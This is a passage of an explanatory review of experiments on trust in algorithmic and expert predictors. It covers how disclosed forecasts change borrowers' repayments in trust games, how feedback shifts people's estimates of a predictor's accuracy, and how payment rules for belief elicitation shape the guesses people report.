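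The "human experts" were 35 researchers in psychology, economics and information systems, who each judged 15 invented borrowers. Bauer and Gill trained a decision tree to imitate the researchers' judgements, used it to make the "expert" forecasts, and told borrowers that these forecasts followed a rule defined by a group of experts. Both kinds of forecast came from a model, so the conditions mainly test how people respond to the two labels.

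### Guesses about the hit rate and about investors

After deciding how much to repay, the borrowers guessed how often the forecasts were right and what 25 investors from a pilot study had estimated that rate to be. The researchers paid for close guesses but told the borrowers nothing about the predictor's performance.

| | Algorithm | Human experts |
|---|---|---|
| Borrowers' own estimate | 62.8% | 63.8% |
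| Hit rate on test data | 63% | Not reported |
| What borrowers thought investors believed | 63.6% | 73.1% |
| What investors believed | 66.9% | 66.0% |

The borrowers' average estimate for the algorithm was almost identical to its test score. However, the question was about participants in the baseline condition, and for them the paper reports only an AUC of 0.567, not far above the 0.5 of random guessing. The hit rate can't be worked out from the AUC alone.

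The borrowers' average guess may also have been close to the predictor's accuracy by luck. The *Golden Balls* viewers, who had no figures to go on, guessed about 60%, so people may give numbers in the low sixties whenever they think a predictor is somewhat better than chance. If so, these borrowers would have given much the same answer for a far better predictor. As with the investors in the earlier trust game, we can also infer little from the average about how accurate individual guesses were.

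Borrowers were less accurate about what investors believed. They thought investors had considerably more faith in experts than in the algorithm, but both groups rated the two about equally. Bauer and Gill call this mistake "second-order algorithm aversion", the belief that other people distrust algorithms. The investors' averages are imprecise because there were only 25 investors, but they show no sign of the ten-point gap that borrowers expected.

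### How far repayments moved

The next table shows how much borrowers repaid on average and how much they thought the investor expected, both in MU.

| | Repaid, "will repay" forecast | Repaid, "will not repay" forecast | Thought investor expected, "will repay" | Thought investor expected, "will not repay" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm, public | 13.45 | 9.13 | 13.76 | 5.79 |
| Algorithm, private | 13.22 | 10.45 | 13.96 | 9.14 |
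| Experts, public | 13.77 | 12.03 | 13.77 | 6.37 |
| Experts, private | 13.58 | 10.74 | 14.44 | 10.27 |

In the baseline, borrowers repaid 12.15 MU and thought the investor expected 12.56.

After a favourable forecast, borrowers repaid between 1.1 and 1.6 MU more than in the baseline, whether the forecast came from the algorithm or from experts, and whether it was public (seen by the investor) or private. After an unfavourable forecast, they repaid about 1.5 MU less if it was private, 3 MU less if it was public and came from the algorithm, and almost the same as in the baseline if it was public and came from experts. The effects of the algorithm's private forecasts are the least certain, since they were only marginally significant.

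An investor who overrode the algorithm's negative forecast would have lost money on average if the borrower knew she had done so. She gave up 10 MU and got back 9.13, whereas borrowers who knew of no forecast repaid an average of 12.15. These averages include every borrower in each condition, not only those for whom the model really forecast a low repayment. Still, they are a reason for caution about the earlier trust game, in which 65% of the borrowers with a negative forecast would have repaid. Those borrowers made their choices before the model made any forecast. If they had known that the investor had seen a negative forecast and invested anyway, fewer might have repaid, and ignoring negative forecasts might have been worse advice.

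To find out who changed their behaviour, Bauer and Gill sorted borrowers by a survey question that measures how inclined people are to return a favour. When the algorithm's forecasts were public, the more reciprocal borrowers repaid 9.49 MU after a negative forecast, compared with 13.73 in the baseline. The less reciprocal ones repaid 12.46 after a positive forecast, compared with 9.41. Borrowers therefore moved towards forecasts that contradicted their type, while forecasts that matched it had no significant effect. The types are approximate, because in the baseline the survey question correctly indicated whether someone would repay more than 10 MU only 63.4% of the time.

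### Why borrowers might act as forecast

Bauer and Gill's explanation is that people dislike disappointing others, and that a forecast changes what borrowers think the investor expects. They suggest it does so in two ways.

One possible explanation is anchoring, since borrowers seem to have used the forecast as a starting point for guessing what the investor expected. In the private conditions, the investor had not seen the forecast, so it could not have lowered her expectations. Yet after a negative forecast from the algorithm, borrowers thought she expected only 9.14 MU, compared with 12.56 MU at baseline. The shift was larger among people who scored high on openness to experience or low on self-esteem, two groups that earlier studies found to be more prone to anchoring. The groups compared were small, so this is only modest evidence.

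The other is what economists call moral wiggle room, an ambiguity that people use as an excuse for selfishness. If an investor has seen a negative forecast and invests anyway, she may be showing trust, or she may not care much about being repaid. A borrower who chooses the second explanation can keep more money without feeling guilty. When the algorithm's negative forecast was public, borrowers thought the investor expected only 5.79 MU.

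The differences in repayment between the baseline and the algorithm conditions almost disappear once the analysis accounts for these beliefs. This fits the explanation, but borrowers stated their beliefs after deciding how much to repay, so some may have chosen a belief that justified their decision. Bauer and Gill describe their evidence as consistent with the two mechanisms but not conclusive. They also cannot rule out that some people simply like to prove predictions right.

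Borrowers do not always repay less when they think the investor expects little. When the experts' negative forecast was public, borrowers thought the investor expected only 6.37 MU, but they repaid 12.03. Bauer and Gill suggest that these borrowers saw the investment as kind. They believed that investors considered expert forecasts highly accurate, so investing despite a negative one would look like taking a larger risk for the borrower's sake.

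In further support of this account, borrowers repaid more after a public negative forecast if they thought the investor considered the forecasts more accurate. Beliefs about a predictor's accuracy may therefore affect cooperation itself, as well as people's use of the forecasts. The borrowers who were generous towards investors for defying the experts were probably acting on a mistaken belief, because investors didn't think the experts were more accurate than the algorithm.

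### How disclosure changes the hit rate

The invented example from the first section shows how this affects calibration. The predictor is right about 64 of 100 borrowers and wrong about the other 36. Suppose the borrowers learn their forecasts, and a quarter of those 36 decide to act as forecast.

| | Before disclosure | After disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| "Will repay" forecast, repays | 48 | 54 |
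| "Will repay" forecast, does not repay | 24 | 18 |
| "Will not repay" forecast, repays | 12 | 9 |
| "Will not repay" forecast, does not repay | 16 | 19 |
| Hit rate | 64% | 73% |
| Base rate | 60% | 63% |

Someone who estimated the hit rate at 64% was right before disclosure but is nine points too low afterwards, although the model is the same. The forecasts are also more useful to investors after disclosure, because the hit rate now exceeds the base rate by ten points instead of four.

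Some people may react the other way and defy a correct forecast. If *h* is the original hit rate, *s* the share of wrongly forecast people who switch to match their forecast, and *d* the share of correctly forecast people who switch away from theirs, then

new hit rate = *h* + *s*(1 − *h*) − *dh*.

If a quarter of both groups switch, the hit rate in the example falls from 64% to 57%, because more of the forecasts were correct than wrong to begin with. Disclosure raises the hit rate only if the share of people who switch to fulfil a wrong forecast (*s*) is at least 1.8 times the share who switch to defy a correct one (*d*).

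Bauer and Gill report that accuracy was 19.4% higher when the algorithm's forecasts were public than in the baseline, but they don't say whether they mean percentage points. If baseline accuracy matched the test score of 63%, a relative increase would bring it to about 75% and a percentage-point increase to about 82%. The borrowers' average estimate of 62.8% would then be 12 or 20 points too low. If publishing the forecasts led nobody to defy a correct one, between a third and a half of the borrowers whose forecasts would have been wrong must have acted as forecast.

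The AUC rose much less, from 0.567 to 0.603, so the model became only slightly better at ranking borrowers. Some of the increase in the hit rate may therefore have come from a change in how many people repaid overall.

The borrowers were asked about people who had seen no forecasts, and their estimates were not wrong as answers to that question. But an investor deciding how far to rely on a disclosed forecast needs the hit rate after disclosure, which a score from old test data cannot measure. If she judges the predictor by what borrowers do after disclosure, she may conclude that it predicted them well from the start. Bauer and Gill warn that people may then stop overriding it, and that a model retrained on such outcomes could become more biased.

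### Forecasts of a person's own choice in other settings

Naito and Shirado (2026), in *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*, told people that an AI had predicted their choice, but not what it had predicted. They ran four studies with 1,305 participants, mostly using a version of Newcomb's problem, a puzzle from decision theory. Box A held $1. Box B held $3 if the AI had predicted that the participant would take only box B, and nothing if it had predicted that she would take both. The contents were already fixed, so taking both boxes always paid $1 more. Yet in the largest study, 42% to 45% of participants took only box B when they believed an AI had predicted their choice, compared with 15% when a random generator had determined the contents. The AI made no actual predictions, but participants estimated that it would match their choice about 62% of the time. Those who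 took only box B did not give significantly higher estimates than those who took both. If a participant treats her own choice as evidence of what the AI predicted, taking only box B pays more on average only if the AI is right more than two thirds of the time. The average estimate was below that, so belief in the AI's accuracy does not seem enough to explain the choice.

In Gorny, Groos and Strobel's *Do Personalized AI Predictions Change Subsequent Decision-Outcomes?* (2024), 754 people played a dictator game, in which they decided how much of 200 points to give to a stranger who had no say. A model forecast whether each person would give up to 25%, between 25% and 50%, or more. The control group, who saw no forecasts, gave 35.8% on average, while people who saw their forecasts gave between 31% and 32%. But the forecasts had no significant effect on how far people strayed from the predicted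 range. The least generous group, who gave 29%, never saw their forecasts because a human overseer had decided to withhold them, so the content of the forecasts cannot fully explain why people gave less. The model was right 61.7% of the time on test data and for 61% of the participants. The researchers did not ask participants to estimate its accuracy. They told them it was about 85% more accurate than a random guess and asked them to rate that figure on a five-point scale. About 70% of the decisions in the researchers' data were in the middle range, so always predicting that range would have been right more often than the model.

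Several things could explain why these forecasts, unlike Bauer and Gill's, did not fulfil themselves. The model predicted the middle range for 710 of the 754 people, so there were few unusual forecasts for anyone to move towards. Each person saw at most one forecast, so nobody could compare two. The recipient had not taken a risk by trusting anyone, so the giver had less reason to think about what the recipient expected. Some people may also have resisted the forecast. Among participants who scored high on a measure of dislike for being told what to do, those who saw a forecast tended to give less than it implied.

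Naito and Shirado also tested whether people's estimates of the AI's accuracy keep up when its predictions come true more often. They had 201 people play the box game for five rounds and told them after each round what the AI had predicted. For half of the participants, the AI always predicted that they would take both boxes, so box B was always empty. Because box B alone paid nothing, more and more of them took both, and by the last round 69% were acting as predicted. Across both halves, the AI's hit rate rose from 50.7% to 59.2%, while the average estimate stayed near 57.6%. The researchers' regression implies that estimates rose by about one point a round in the group for whom box B was always empty, reaching about 60%, and fell by slightly more than one point a round in the other group. People in the first group did notice that the AI was right more often, but their estimates rose much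 less than its hit rate.

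## How feedback changes estimates of accuracy

People who see a predictor's results tend to adjust their estimates of its accuracy in the right direction, but not far enough. Most of the evidence for this comes from tasks that don't involve cooperation. No published trust-game or prisoner's-dilemma experiment appears to have compared people who were shown how often a predictor was right with people who weren't. Bauer and colleagues withheld the results from all their investors. Ignat and colleagues let all their players see what their partners did, and Naito and Shirado told everyone in their repeated box game what the AI had predicted.

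The evidence below is therefore indirect. It also comes mainly from experiments in which people saw every result, which an investor in an ordinary trust game does not.

### Why investors would see only some of the errors

An investor who follows a wrong "will repay" forecast loses her money and so learns that the forecast was wrong. She can discover that a "will not repay" forecast is wrong only by overriding it, because if she follows it, she keeps her 10 MU and never learns what the borrower would have done.

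This can badly distort her view of the predictor. Of every 100 forecasts that Bauer and colleagues' investors saw, about 62 were positive, and 56 of those were correct. Only 14 of the 38 negative forecasts were correct. The table shows what different investors would have seen if they had learned the result of each investment immediately.

| Investor | Results seen per 100 forecasts | Share of those forecasts that were correct |
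|---|---|---|
| Follows every forecast | 62 | 90% |
| Overrides as often as investors with plain forecasts did | 60 | 81% |
| Invests with everybody | 100 | 70% |

An investor who followed every forecast and took her results at face value would have overestimated the hit rate by 20 points, because her results show only the predictor's precision, the share of its positive forecasts that are correct. If a predictor's positive forecasts were less accurate than its negative ones, she would underestimate the hit rate.

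She would also not learn that 65% of the borrowers with negative forecasts would have repaid, which matters most for her earnings. She can find this out only by investing despite negative forecasts. That would have been profitable here, but it usually loses money. In the invented example from the first section, where 43% of the borrowers with negative forecasts repay, she loses 1.4 MU on average each time she does this.

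Researchers can avoid this problem because the strategy method gives them every borrower's answer in advance. They could show one group of investors all the results, another group only the results of their own investments, and a third group no results. Everyone would estimate the hit rate after each block of rounds. With Bauer and colleagues' predictor, estimates should move towards 70% in the group that sees all the results and towards 80% or 90% in the group that sees only the results of its own investments.

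### Full and one-sided feedback about strangers

In *Why So Cynical?*, Fetchenhauer and Dunning (2010) made almost this comparison, but without a predictor. Participants watched short videos of strangers, decided whether to trust each one in an economic game, and estimated how trustworthy the strangers were.

According to Jeremy Dean's summary of the study, *The Trust Gap*, each of the 120 participants had €7.50 and watched 56 videos. If a participant handed over the money, the pot grew to €30, and the stranger could return half or keep everything. Trusting therefore brought €15 or nothing, so the break-even probability that the stranger would return half was one half, as in Bauer and colleagues' game.

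Some participants always learned what each stranger had decided, others learned it only after trusting that stranger, and a third group never learned it. Participants initially thought that 52% of the strangers would share the money, but 80% did. Those who always learned the decision raised their estimate to 71% and handed over their money 70% of the time. They were less cynical than the other two groups.

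One-sided feedback didn't work as well as full feedback, which is a little surprising. If participants couldn't tell from a video who was trustworthy, about 80% of the people they trusted would have repaid them, so they would have seen fewer outcomes than with full feedback but the same rate of repayment. Perhaps they credited their own judgement and assumed that the people they turned away would have kept the money. An investor with a predictor might credit the predictor in the same way.

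Psychologie Aktuell's *If only we knew how trustworthy we are* quotes Fetchenhauer and colleagues on another possible reason for the cynicism, called error management. Trusting the wrong person may have done more harm than missing a good partner, so people may lean towards suspicion. The two explanations are compatible, since suspicious people also collect less evidence against their suspicions.

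The pessimism is well established. In two earlier studies that Dunning, Schlösser and Fetchenhauer describe in *Trust versus Rationality*, participants put the chance that their partner would return money at 45% and 59% on average, when the true figures were 79% and 90%.

An investor who underestimates how many borrowers are willing to repay will overrate the usefulness of the forecasts. With full feedback on twenty borrowers, investors in Bauer and colleagues' study would have seen about 14 correct forecasts and 16 people willing to repay, and they might have learned more from the second number than from the first.

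But correcting people's beliefs may change their behaviour less than one would expect. In the studies that Dunning and colleagues describe, participants also stated the lowest chance of winning at which they would bet the same money in a lottery. By that standard, only 30% of them thought well enough of their partner to hand over the money, yet 64% did so in one study and 56% in the other. Dunning and colleagues argue that people trust strangers partly because they feel they ought to, and because refusing would call the other person's character into question. An investor who feels this way might keep overriding negative forecasts whatever she learns about their accuracy.

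### How little a short record shows

Even an investor who saw every result would learn the hit rate slowly. If a predictor's true hit rate is *h*, the share of correct forecasts in a record of *n* forecasts varies around *h* with a standard deviation of

√(*h*(1 − *h*)/*n*).

If a predictor's true hit rate is 70%, the standard deviation of its observed hit rate is 14.5 percentage points over ten forecasts and 10.2 over twenty. So an observed hit rate between about 55% and 85% over ten forecasts is quite ordinary for such a predictor.

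Twenty forecasts are not enough to reliably tell a predictor that is right 70% of the time from one that is right 80% of the time. The 70% predictor gets at least 16 of them right about 24% of the time, and the 80% predictor gets 14 or fewer right about 20% of the time. An investor would need to see about 320 forecasts to have a 95% chance of estimating a predictor's accuracy to within five percentage points.

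A short record can still help an investor judge whether most borrowers with negative forecasts are repayers. Of twenty forecasts from Bauer and colleagues' predictor, about eight would be negative. With full feedback, there is about a 70% chance that she would see more than half of those eight borrowers turn out to be repayers. That evidence would be weak, but it would favour the more profitable choice.

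Suppose now that the instructions state a hit rate of 70% and the investor then sees the predictor get only five out of ten right. She shouldn't ignore the record, but she shouldn't switch to 50% either. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, tells her how to combine the two. A simple way to apply it is to treat the stated figure as an imaginary earlier record. If she gives it the weight of ten forecasts, seven of them correct, her new estimate is

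(7 + 5) / (10 + 10) = 60%.

If she gives it the weight of 100 forecasts, her new estimate is (70 + 5) / (100 + 10), or about 68%. She gets the same result whether she updates after every forecast or once at the end.

It is difficult to choose how much weight to give a stated figure. It should get a lot if it comes from a large test on similar people, and less if the people differ. For example, Bauer and colleagues' predictor had lower recall for the borrowers that investors met than in the test the investors had read about. An investor who was certain of the stated figure would have been slow to notice the gap.

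### Feedback on forecasts of second dates

Much of the research on stated and observed accuracy has used speed dating. One example is the 2019 study by Ming Yin and colleagues, which found that a model's stated accuracy mattered less once people had observed its performance. Zhuoran Lu and Ming Yin later found that people with little feedback judge a model by how often it agrees with them.

*Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* (Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues, 2024) used the same kind of task to compare feedback with explanations. It is one of the closer parallels to a trust game because the forecasts were about other people's choices. But nobody had to trust anybody with money, and the outcome being forecast, a second date, depends on two people.

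The researchers ran the experiment twice, with 800 people from Amazon Mechanical Turk and 711 from Prolific. Participants read about twelve couples (two for practice) who had met at a speed-dating event. The descriptions gave each person's age and race, how the two had rated each other on qualities such as attractiveness and sincerity, and how similar their interests were. Participants estimated each couple's chance of a second date from 0% to 100%. They then went through the same couples again, saw an AI's estimate for each, and could revise their own.

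Ahn and colleagues randomly assigned people to six groups. Two groups saw no explanation of the AI's estimates, two saw a chart of what influenced the model's estimates overall, and two saw a chart of what influenced the estimate for that particular couple, made with LIME, the method Bauer and colleagues used. In each pair, only one group learned after every revised estimate whether the couple had gone on a second date.

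The researchers measured reliance as the weight people gave the AI's estimate when revising their own. The table shows the effect of feedback in standard deviations, and each value is the midpoint of the published confidence interval.

| Effect of feedback on | Mechanical Turk | Prolific |
|---|---|---|
| Weight given to the AI's estimate | +0.30 | +0.27 |
| Absolute error of the final estimate | −0.16 | −0.05 (not significant) |
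| Squared error of the final estimate | −0.07 (not significant) | +0.07 (not significant) |

Feedback clearly increased reliance. Explanations had smaller effects, most of which were not statistically significant and depended on how the researchers defined the measure. Combining explanations with feedback had no detectable additional effect.

The improvement in accuracy is doubtful. Ahn and colleagues mainly measured absolute error, the distance between the estimate and what happened, counting a second date as 100% and no second date as 0%. People can lower their average absolute error by exaggerating. If a couple has a 72% chance of a second date, an honest estimate of 72% has an average absolute error of about 40 points, while an estimate of 100% has an average of 28. The honest estimate does better on squared error, which penalises large misses more heavily. Squared error also determined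 participants' bonuses, and feedback did not improve their accuracy by that measure.

Participants' estimates became more extreme with feedback. They moved past the AI's estimate in 21% of cases, compared with 8% without feedback, and away from it in 7%, compared with 3%. They saw only whether a date took place, which may have taught them that an extreme estimate looks good when it is right. Part of the apparent gain in accuracy could come from more extreme estimates rather than a better understanding of when the AI was right.

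Participants with feedback generally relied on the AI more as they moved from one couple to the next. But when following it had made their estimate worse than their own first one, they relied on it less for the next couple, and their errors increased. Participants without feedback showed no such drop, presumably because they couldn't know that the advice had hurt them. One result shows little about a predictor, so relying on it less after a single miss is usually an overreaction.

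Ahn and colleagues did not ask people to estimate the AI's hit rate, so it is unclear whether feedback made anyone better at judging its accuracy. Participants may have relied more on the AI because they thought it was more accurate, or because feedback showed them how poor their own guesses were.

### How far estimates move after each result

In a newer experiment, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) did ask participants for these estimates, after every result. Their paper, *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human–AI Interaction*, reports 7,200 trials in which 240 people worked with an AI assistant on three kinds of task, with ten questions of each kind. Participants judged whether sentences were grammatical, planned one-day trips and answered questions about pictures, so none of the tasks involved predicting people.

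The researchers scripted the AI assistant's answers so that 30% were right for grammar, 60% for travel and 90% for pictures, and they varied the order of the tasks. On each question, participants either answered themselves or let the AI answer. Whichever they chose, they then saw both the AI's answer and the correct one, and estimated the chance that the AI would get the next question right.

To judge these estimates, Biswas and colleagues needed to know how much weight each person gave to her starting belief. They worked this out by asking her, before each task, how accurate she would think the AI was if its next answer was correct and if it was incorrect. Someone who starts at 70% and gives this the weight of ten observations should answer about 73% and 64%. A wider gap between the two answers implies a lower weight, and the weight determines how far she should move her estimate after each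 later result.

People adjusted their estimates in the right direction, but only about half as far as they should have. The estimated adjustment was 52% of the Bayesian one when the researchers kept only people whose answers to the two questions made sense, and 47% to 49% under looser rules. The person who starts at 70% and sees a wrong answer should drop to about 64%, but with half the adjustment she drops only to about 67%.

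Participants updated half as far as their own earlier answers implied they would. Some may have exaggerated when they imagined how they would react. Careless answers to the hypothetical questions would also make their updating look slower than it was. Still, Naito and Shirado's participants also updated slowly, in a different task and by a different measure.

Participants also carried their opinions of the AI from one task to the next. Each extra ten points in someone's rating at the end of one task went with a rating about three points higher at the start of the next. Biswas and colleagues regard this as a mistake, because a rational person would start afresh. That seems too strict, since the assistant was supposedly the same system, and a system that does well at one task may be better at others. But carrying opinions over was misleading in this experiment, where the AI's hit rate ranged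 from 30% to 90%. Investors in a trust game may likewise arrive with an opinion of the predictor formed elsewhere, perhaps while using a chatbot.

These estimates affected whether participants let the AI answer. Other things equal, a participant's odds of doing so were about 21% higher if she rated the AI's accuracy ten points higher, and about 14% lower if she was ten points more confident in her own ability. Her self-confidence therefore seems to matter nearly as much as her opinion of the AI.

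### When a predictor gets worse and then recovers

Right-or-wrong feedback is noisy, so it is reasonable to respond to it cautiously. But people also use good advice too little when the feedback is much more informative. Love, Gronau and colleagues (2024, *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy*) asked 89 people to estimate the proportions of blue and orange in a patch of coloured dots, about a hundred times each. After each estimate, participants saw a computer's recommendation, gave a second estimate, and then saw the true proportion and the size of every error.

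The recommendations were excellent at first, then poor for twenty trials, then excellent again.

| | Before | Poor phase | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error of first estimate (points) | 3.06 | 2.91 | 2.75 |
| Average error of recommendation (points) | 0.75 | 5.00 | 0.75 |
| Average error of second estimate (points) | 1.58 | 2.75 | 1.79 |
| Weight given to recommendation | 0.57 | 0.32 | 0.46 |

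Participants noticed the change and adjusted in the right direction, but not by enough. If the errors of two estimates are independent, the best way to combine them is to weight each by its precision. By a rough calculation from these errors, participants should have given the recommendation a weight of about 0.95 in the good phases and 0.3 in the poor one. The weight they gave it was about right in the poor phase but far too low in the good phases.

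After the recommendations became accurate again, participants gave them less weight than before, and their second estimates were worse than in the opening phase even though their first estimates had improved. Love and colleagues suggest that this is because one large error disproves the belief that a machine is always close, but an erratic machine is sometimes right, so one accurate answer does not disprove the belief that it is erratic.

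Most people moved a fixed share of the way towards the recommendation, however far away it was. They did not become much more suspicious when a recommendation looked odd. On the first trial of the poor phase, before they had seen any feedback from that phase, they still gave the recommendation a weight of 0.50, compared with 0.59 on the previous trial. The weight fell to 0.32 only after they saw the results. If investors in a trust game behave similarly, they won't recognise a bad predictor just because its forecasts surprise them.

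The task is very different from predicting repayment. A person can see for herself whether a patch looks more orange than blue, and she learns the exact size of each error. Learning about a predictor of cooperation should be harder, because both its predictions and the size of its errors are likely to be harder to judge.

### The same record from an AI, a person and dice

People may also read a record differently depending on who or what produced it. Herold, Lambrecht and Wengström (2025) tested this in *Hot Hands or Cold Bots?* with 900 online participants, and analysed data from 810 of them. Each participant saw 24 records of eight outcomes, each a success or a failure. One group read that the records came from AI models predicting whether a share price would rise or fall, another that they came from people making the same predictions, and a third that they came from dice rolls. The records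 were identical across groups. After each record, participants said whether they would count on the next outcome being a success.

Participants in the AI and human groups chose to count on the next outcome about 80% of the time when a record had five or six successes, and slightly more than 20% of the time when it had only two or three. The difference was smaller in the dice group, at about 65% and 40%.

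Participants could only say yes or no, so the experiment shows which way they lean but not how far their estimates move. Their strong reaction to eight outcomes may reflect only a modest change in those estimates. Someone who starts at 50% and gives that the weight of ten observations should move to 61% if six of the eight outcomes are successes and to 39% if two are, which is enough to change her answer.

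Herold and colleagues conclude that people treat AI as "quasi-human", reacting to its record more than to a record of dice rolls but less than to a person's record. The difference from dice is clear, but the evidence for a difference from people is weaker, since it was significant in the researchers' regression and not in their simpler comparison of the groups. The order of successes and failures made little difference when participants judged AI or people, but with dice they expected a run of successes to end.

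At the end, participants learned how well they had done and chose whether an AI or a person would supply one last record. Among those who had been judging people, 88% switched to the AI after bad feedback and 75% after good feedback. Among those who had been judging the AI, 47% stayed with it after bad feedback and 65% after good feedback. Both groups had seen the same mediocre records, so many participants may have wanted to try something else. Whatever the reason, seeing an AI's mixed record seems to have made the AI less attractive, since 79% to 84% of the dice group, who had seen neither an AI's record nor a person's, chose the AI.

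### Which errors count against a predictor

The calculations so far give every wrong forecast the same weight, but Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI Performance*, found that people judge an AI more harshly for failing at tasks that humans find easy.

Researchers collected 414 school mathematics questions from an international test and measured how hard people found each one. People answered 67% correctly on average, and the tested version of ChatGPT answered 82% correctly. How difficult people found a question was unrelated to whether ChatGPT got it right.

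Another 911 participants then looked at some of the questions and estimated ChatGPT's chance of answering them correctly. The average estimate was 80%, almost exactly right. But participants expected ChatGPT to do better on questions that were easy for humans and worse on hard ones, so their estimates for individual questions accounted for only 0.2% of the variation in ChatGPT's performance. When 222 other participants made the same estimates about a randomly chosen person, the estimates accounted for 39% of the variation in human performance.

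The same assumption affected what people learned from feedback. Participants saw one of ChatGPT's answers, right or wrong, and then revised their estimate for a different question. A wrong answer lowered their estimate more if it was to a question humans find easy, and a right answer raised it more if it was to a hard one. This makes sense for human pupils, since one who can't do simple sums probably can't do algebra. But for this version of ChatGPT, failing an easy question didn't predict worse performance on other questions than failing a hard one did.

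Investors may draw the same sort of conclusion about forecasts of repayment. In Bauer and colleagues' experiment, investors initially relied most on agreeableness, which the predictor hardly used. If the predictor had wrongly forecast that a very agreeable borrower would not repay, an investor might have thought that it had got an easy case wrong and sharply lowered her estimate of its accuracy. She might have excused the same error about a borrower she found hard to judge, although both errors count equally in the hit rate.

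## What paying for guesses does to the estimates

In both trust games with trained predictors, the researchers paid a small fixed reward for any guess of the hit rate that was close enough to the truth. The money probably discouraged careless answers but gave people little reason to refine a reasonable one. An investor who moved her guess ten points away from her real belief would lose less than a cent on average. More elaborate payment rules exist, but people sometimes answer less honestly once they see how those rules work.

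### The published rules

The published documents disagree about what the researchers paid.

| Who guessed | Document | Reward | Guess had to be within |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investors | Registration; description of the design | 3 MU | 20 points |
| Investors | Participants' instructions | 5 MU | 10 points |
| Borrowers | Registration | 5 MU | 15 points |
| Borrowers | Published paper | 2 MU | 5 points |

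The supplement to *Explainable AI and Information Processing*, which reports the first trust game by Bauer, von Zahn and Hinz, contains both rules for investors. Its description of the design matches the plan in the AEA RCT Registry, but in the instructions it reproduces, a closer guess earns a larger reward. The researchers do not explain the difference. Investors could respond only to the rule they read, so the instructions are the better guide to their incentives, whichever rule determined their pay.

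Bauer and Gill registered one rule for the borrowers in April 2022 but reported a different one in the paper. They may have changed the rule before running the experiment, since a registration is only a plan. However, the entry still contained the old rule when they last updated it in July, two months after the first round of data collection.

An MU was worth 10 cents to the borrowers, so by the paper's rule a good guess earned them 20 cents. An MU was worth about 2 cents to the investors, judging by the $1.52 they earned on average from their decisions and guesses.

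### What a tolerance band rewards

Suppose an investor guesses that the share of correct forecasts is *g*, and wins if the true share, *X*, is within a tolerance *w* of *g*. To maximise her chance of winning, she should guess the centre of the band of width 2*w* that she believes is most likely to contain *X*.

If her beliefs are symmetrical around a single peak, this centre is also her average expectation. Otherwise the two can differ. Suppose she thinks there is a 60% chance that the predictor got nine out of ten forecasts right and a 40% chance that it got five right. Her average expectation is 74%, but that is not her best answer under either of the following rules. With a tolerance of 20 points, she should say 70%, which wins in both cases. With a tolerance of 10 points, 74% never wins, and she should say something between 80% and 100%, which wins 60% of the time.

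In *Experimental methods*, a review of ways to measure beliefs, Charness, Gneezy and Rasocha (2021) call this the interval method. They like its simplicity but warn that people with lopsided beliefs may do best by guessing too high or too low.

Someone might believe that each of ten forecasts independently has a 70% chance of being right. The table shows how often three different guesses would win if that were true.

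| Guess | 20-point tolerance | 10-point tolerance |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 92% | 70% |
| 75% | 82% | 50% |
| 80% | 85% | 62% |

The honest guess does best here. A guess of 75% does worse than one of 80%, although it is closer to what she believes. The true share in a block of ten is always a multiple of 10%, so with a 10-point tolerance she wins with a guess of 75% only if seven or eight forecasts are right. With a guess of 70% she also wins if six are right, so 75% is never the better choice, whatever she believes.

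The investors' median guess was 75%. If many gave that answer, rather than 70% for one block and 80% for the other, they were not choosing the guess that paid best. They may have reported a number that felt right, which is what the researchers wanted to know anyway.

The wider tolerance also gives very confident people a reason to move their estimates towards the middle. Someone who believes that each forecast has a 90% chance of being right should say 80%, because if she said 90%, part of her band would be wasted above 100%. But this raises her chance of winning by only about one percentage point, so probably few people would notice.

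### What such small rewards can do

An investor who believes 70% but reports 80% loses an average of 0.2 MU under the 3 MU rule and 0.4 MU under the 5 MU rule. These losses are similar to the average of 0.5 MU at stake in each of the twenty investment decisions.

Larger errors cost more. If the same investor picked a number between 0% and 100% at random, she would lose about 1.6 MU under the first rule and 2.5 MU under the second. If she was annoyed with the predictor and said 50%, she would lose 0.9 or 1.8 MU. These losses are still only a few cents, but they give her some reason to read the question and answer it sincerely.

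Paying an investor for her guesses does not give her the information she lacks. If the disclosed recall had anchored her belief, an honest report of that belief would have been anchored too. A larger reward might have made her think harder about the difference between recall and the hit rate, but she still would not have known the base rate.

### Flat, quadratic and binarised payment

The alternatives reward different features of a person's beliefs. In the table, *g* is the guess and *X* is the true share, both between 0 and 1.

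| Rule | Payment | Guess that pays best |
|---|---|---|
| Flat payment | *c*, whatever the guess | Any |
| Exact match | *F* if *g* = *X* | The most likely value |
| Tolerance band | *F* if *g* is within *w* of *X* | The centre of the most probable band |
| Quadratic scoring | *α* − *β*(*X* − *g*)² | The average expectation |
| Binarised scoring | A prize, with probability 1 − (*X* − *g*)² | The average expectation |

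A flat payment gives people no reason to lie, but it doesn't reward effort either. The *Golden Balls* viewers earned $1 if they named exactly how many of ten flags would be right, so they had a reason to give the number they thought most likely.

Quadratic scoring rewards the average because the expected squared error has two parts:

average of (*X* − *g*)² = variance of *X* + (average of *X* − *g*)².

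The guess affects only the second part, which is zero when she reports her average expectation. If her report is ten points off, she loses *β* × 0.01. With *β* set at 5 MU, that is 0.05 MU, an eighth of what the same misreport costs under the 5 MU tolerance band in the example above. The quadratic rule therefore rewards people for reporting the more useful number but gives them less reason to be precise about it.

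It also assumes that people care only about their average pay. For a yes-or-no event, such as whether one particular forecast is right, *X* is either 1 or 0. Someone who says 50% gets the same payment either way, which appeals to a cautious person even if she believes the chance is 80%.

Hossain and Okui (2009), in *The Binarized Scoring Rule of Belief Elicitation*, deal with this by paying participants in chances to win a prize. The researcher draws a random number, and the participant wins if her squared error is smaller than that number. Her attitude to risk then doesn't matter, as with the bonus for *Golden Balls* viewers' predictions. Charness and colleagues describe an experiment with coloured balls in which this rule produced more accurate reports than quadratic scoring when the true chance was 25% or 75%. Both rules did poorly when it was 10% or 90%.

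### When people see what the rule pays

Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, tested the binarised rule on questions whose answers participants already had. For example, they told students that a red urn had an eight-in-ten chance of being selected over a blue one, then asked for the chance that it had been selected. A student could win $8. Each student answered ten such questions, and the groups, of about 60 students each, differed in what they knew about the rule.

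| What students knew | Wrong answers, all questions | Wrong answers when the chance was not 50% |
|---|---|---|
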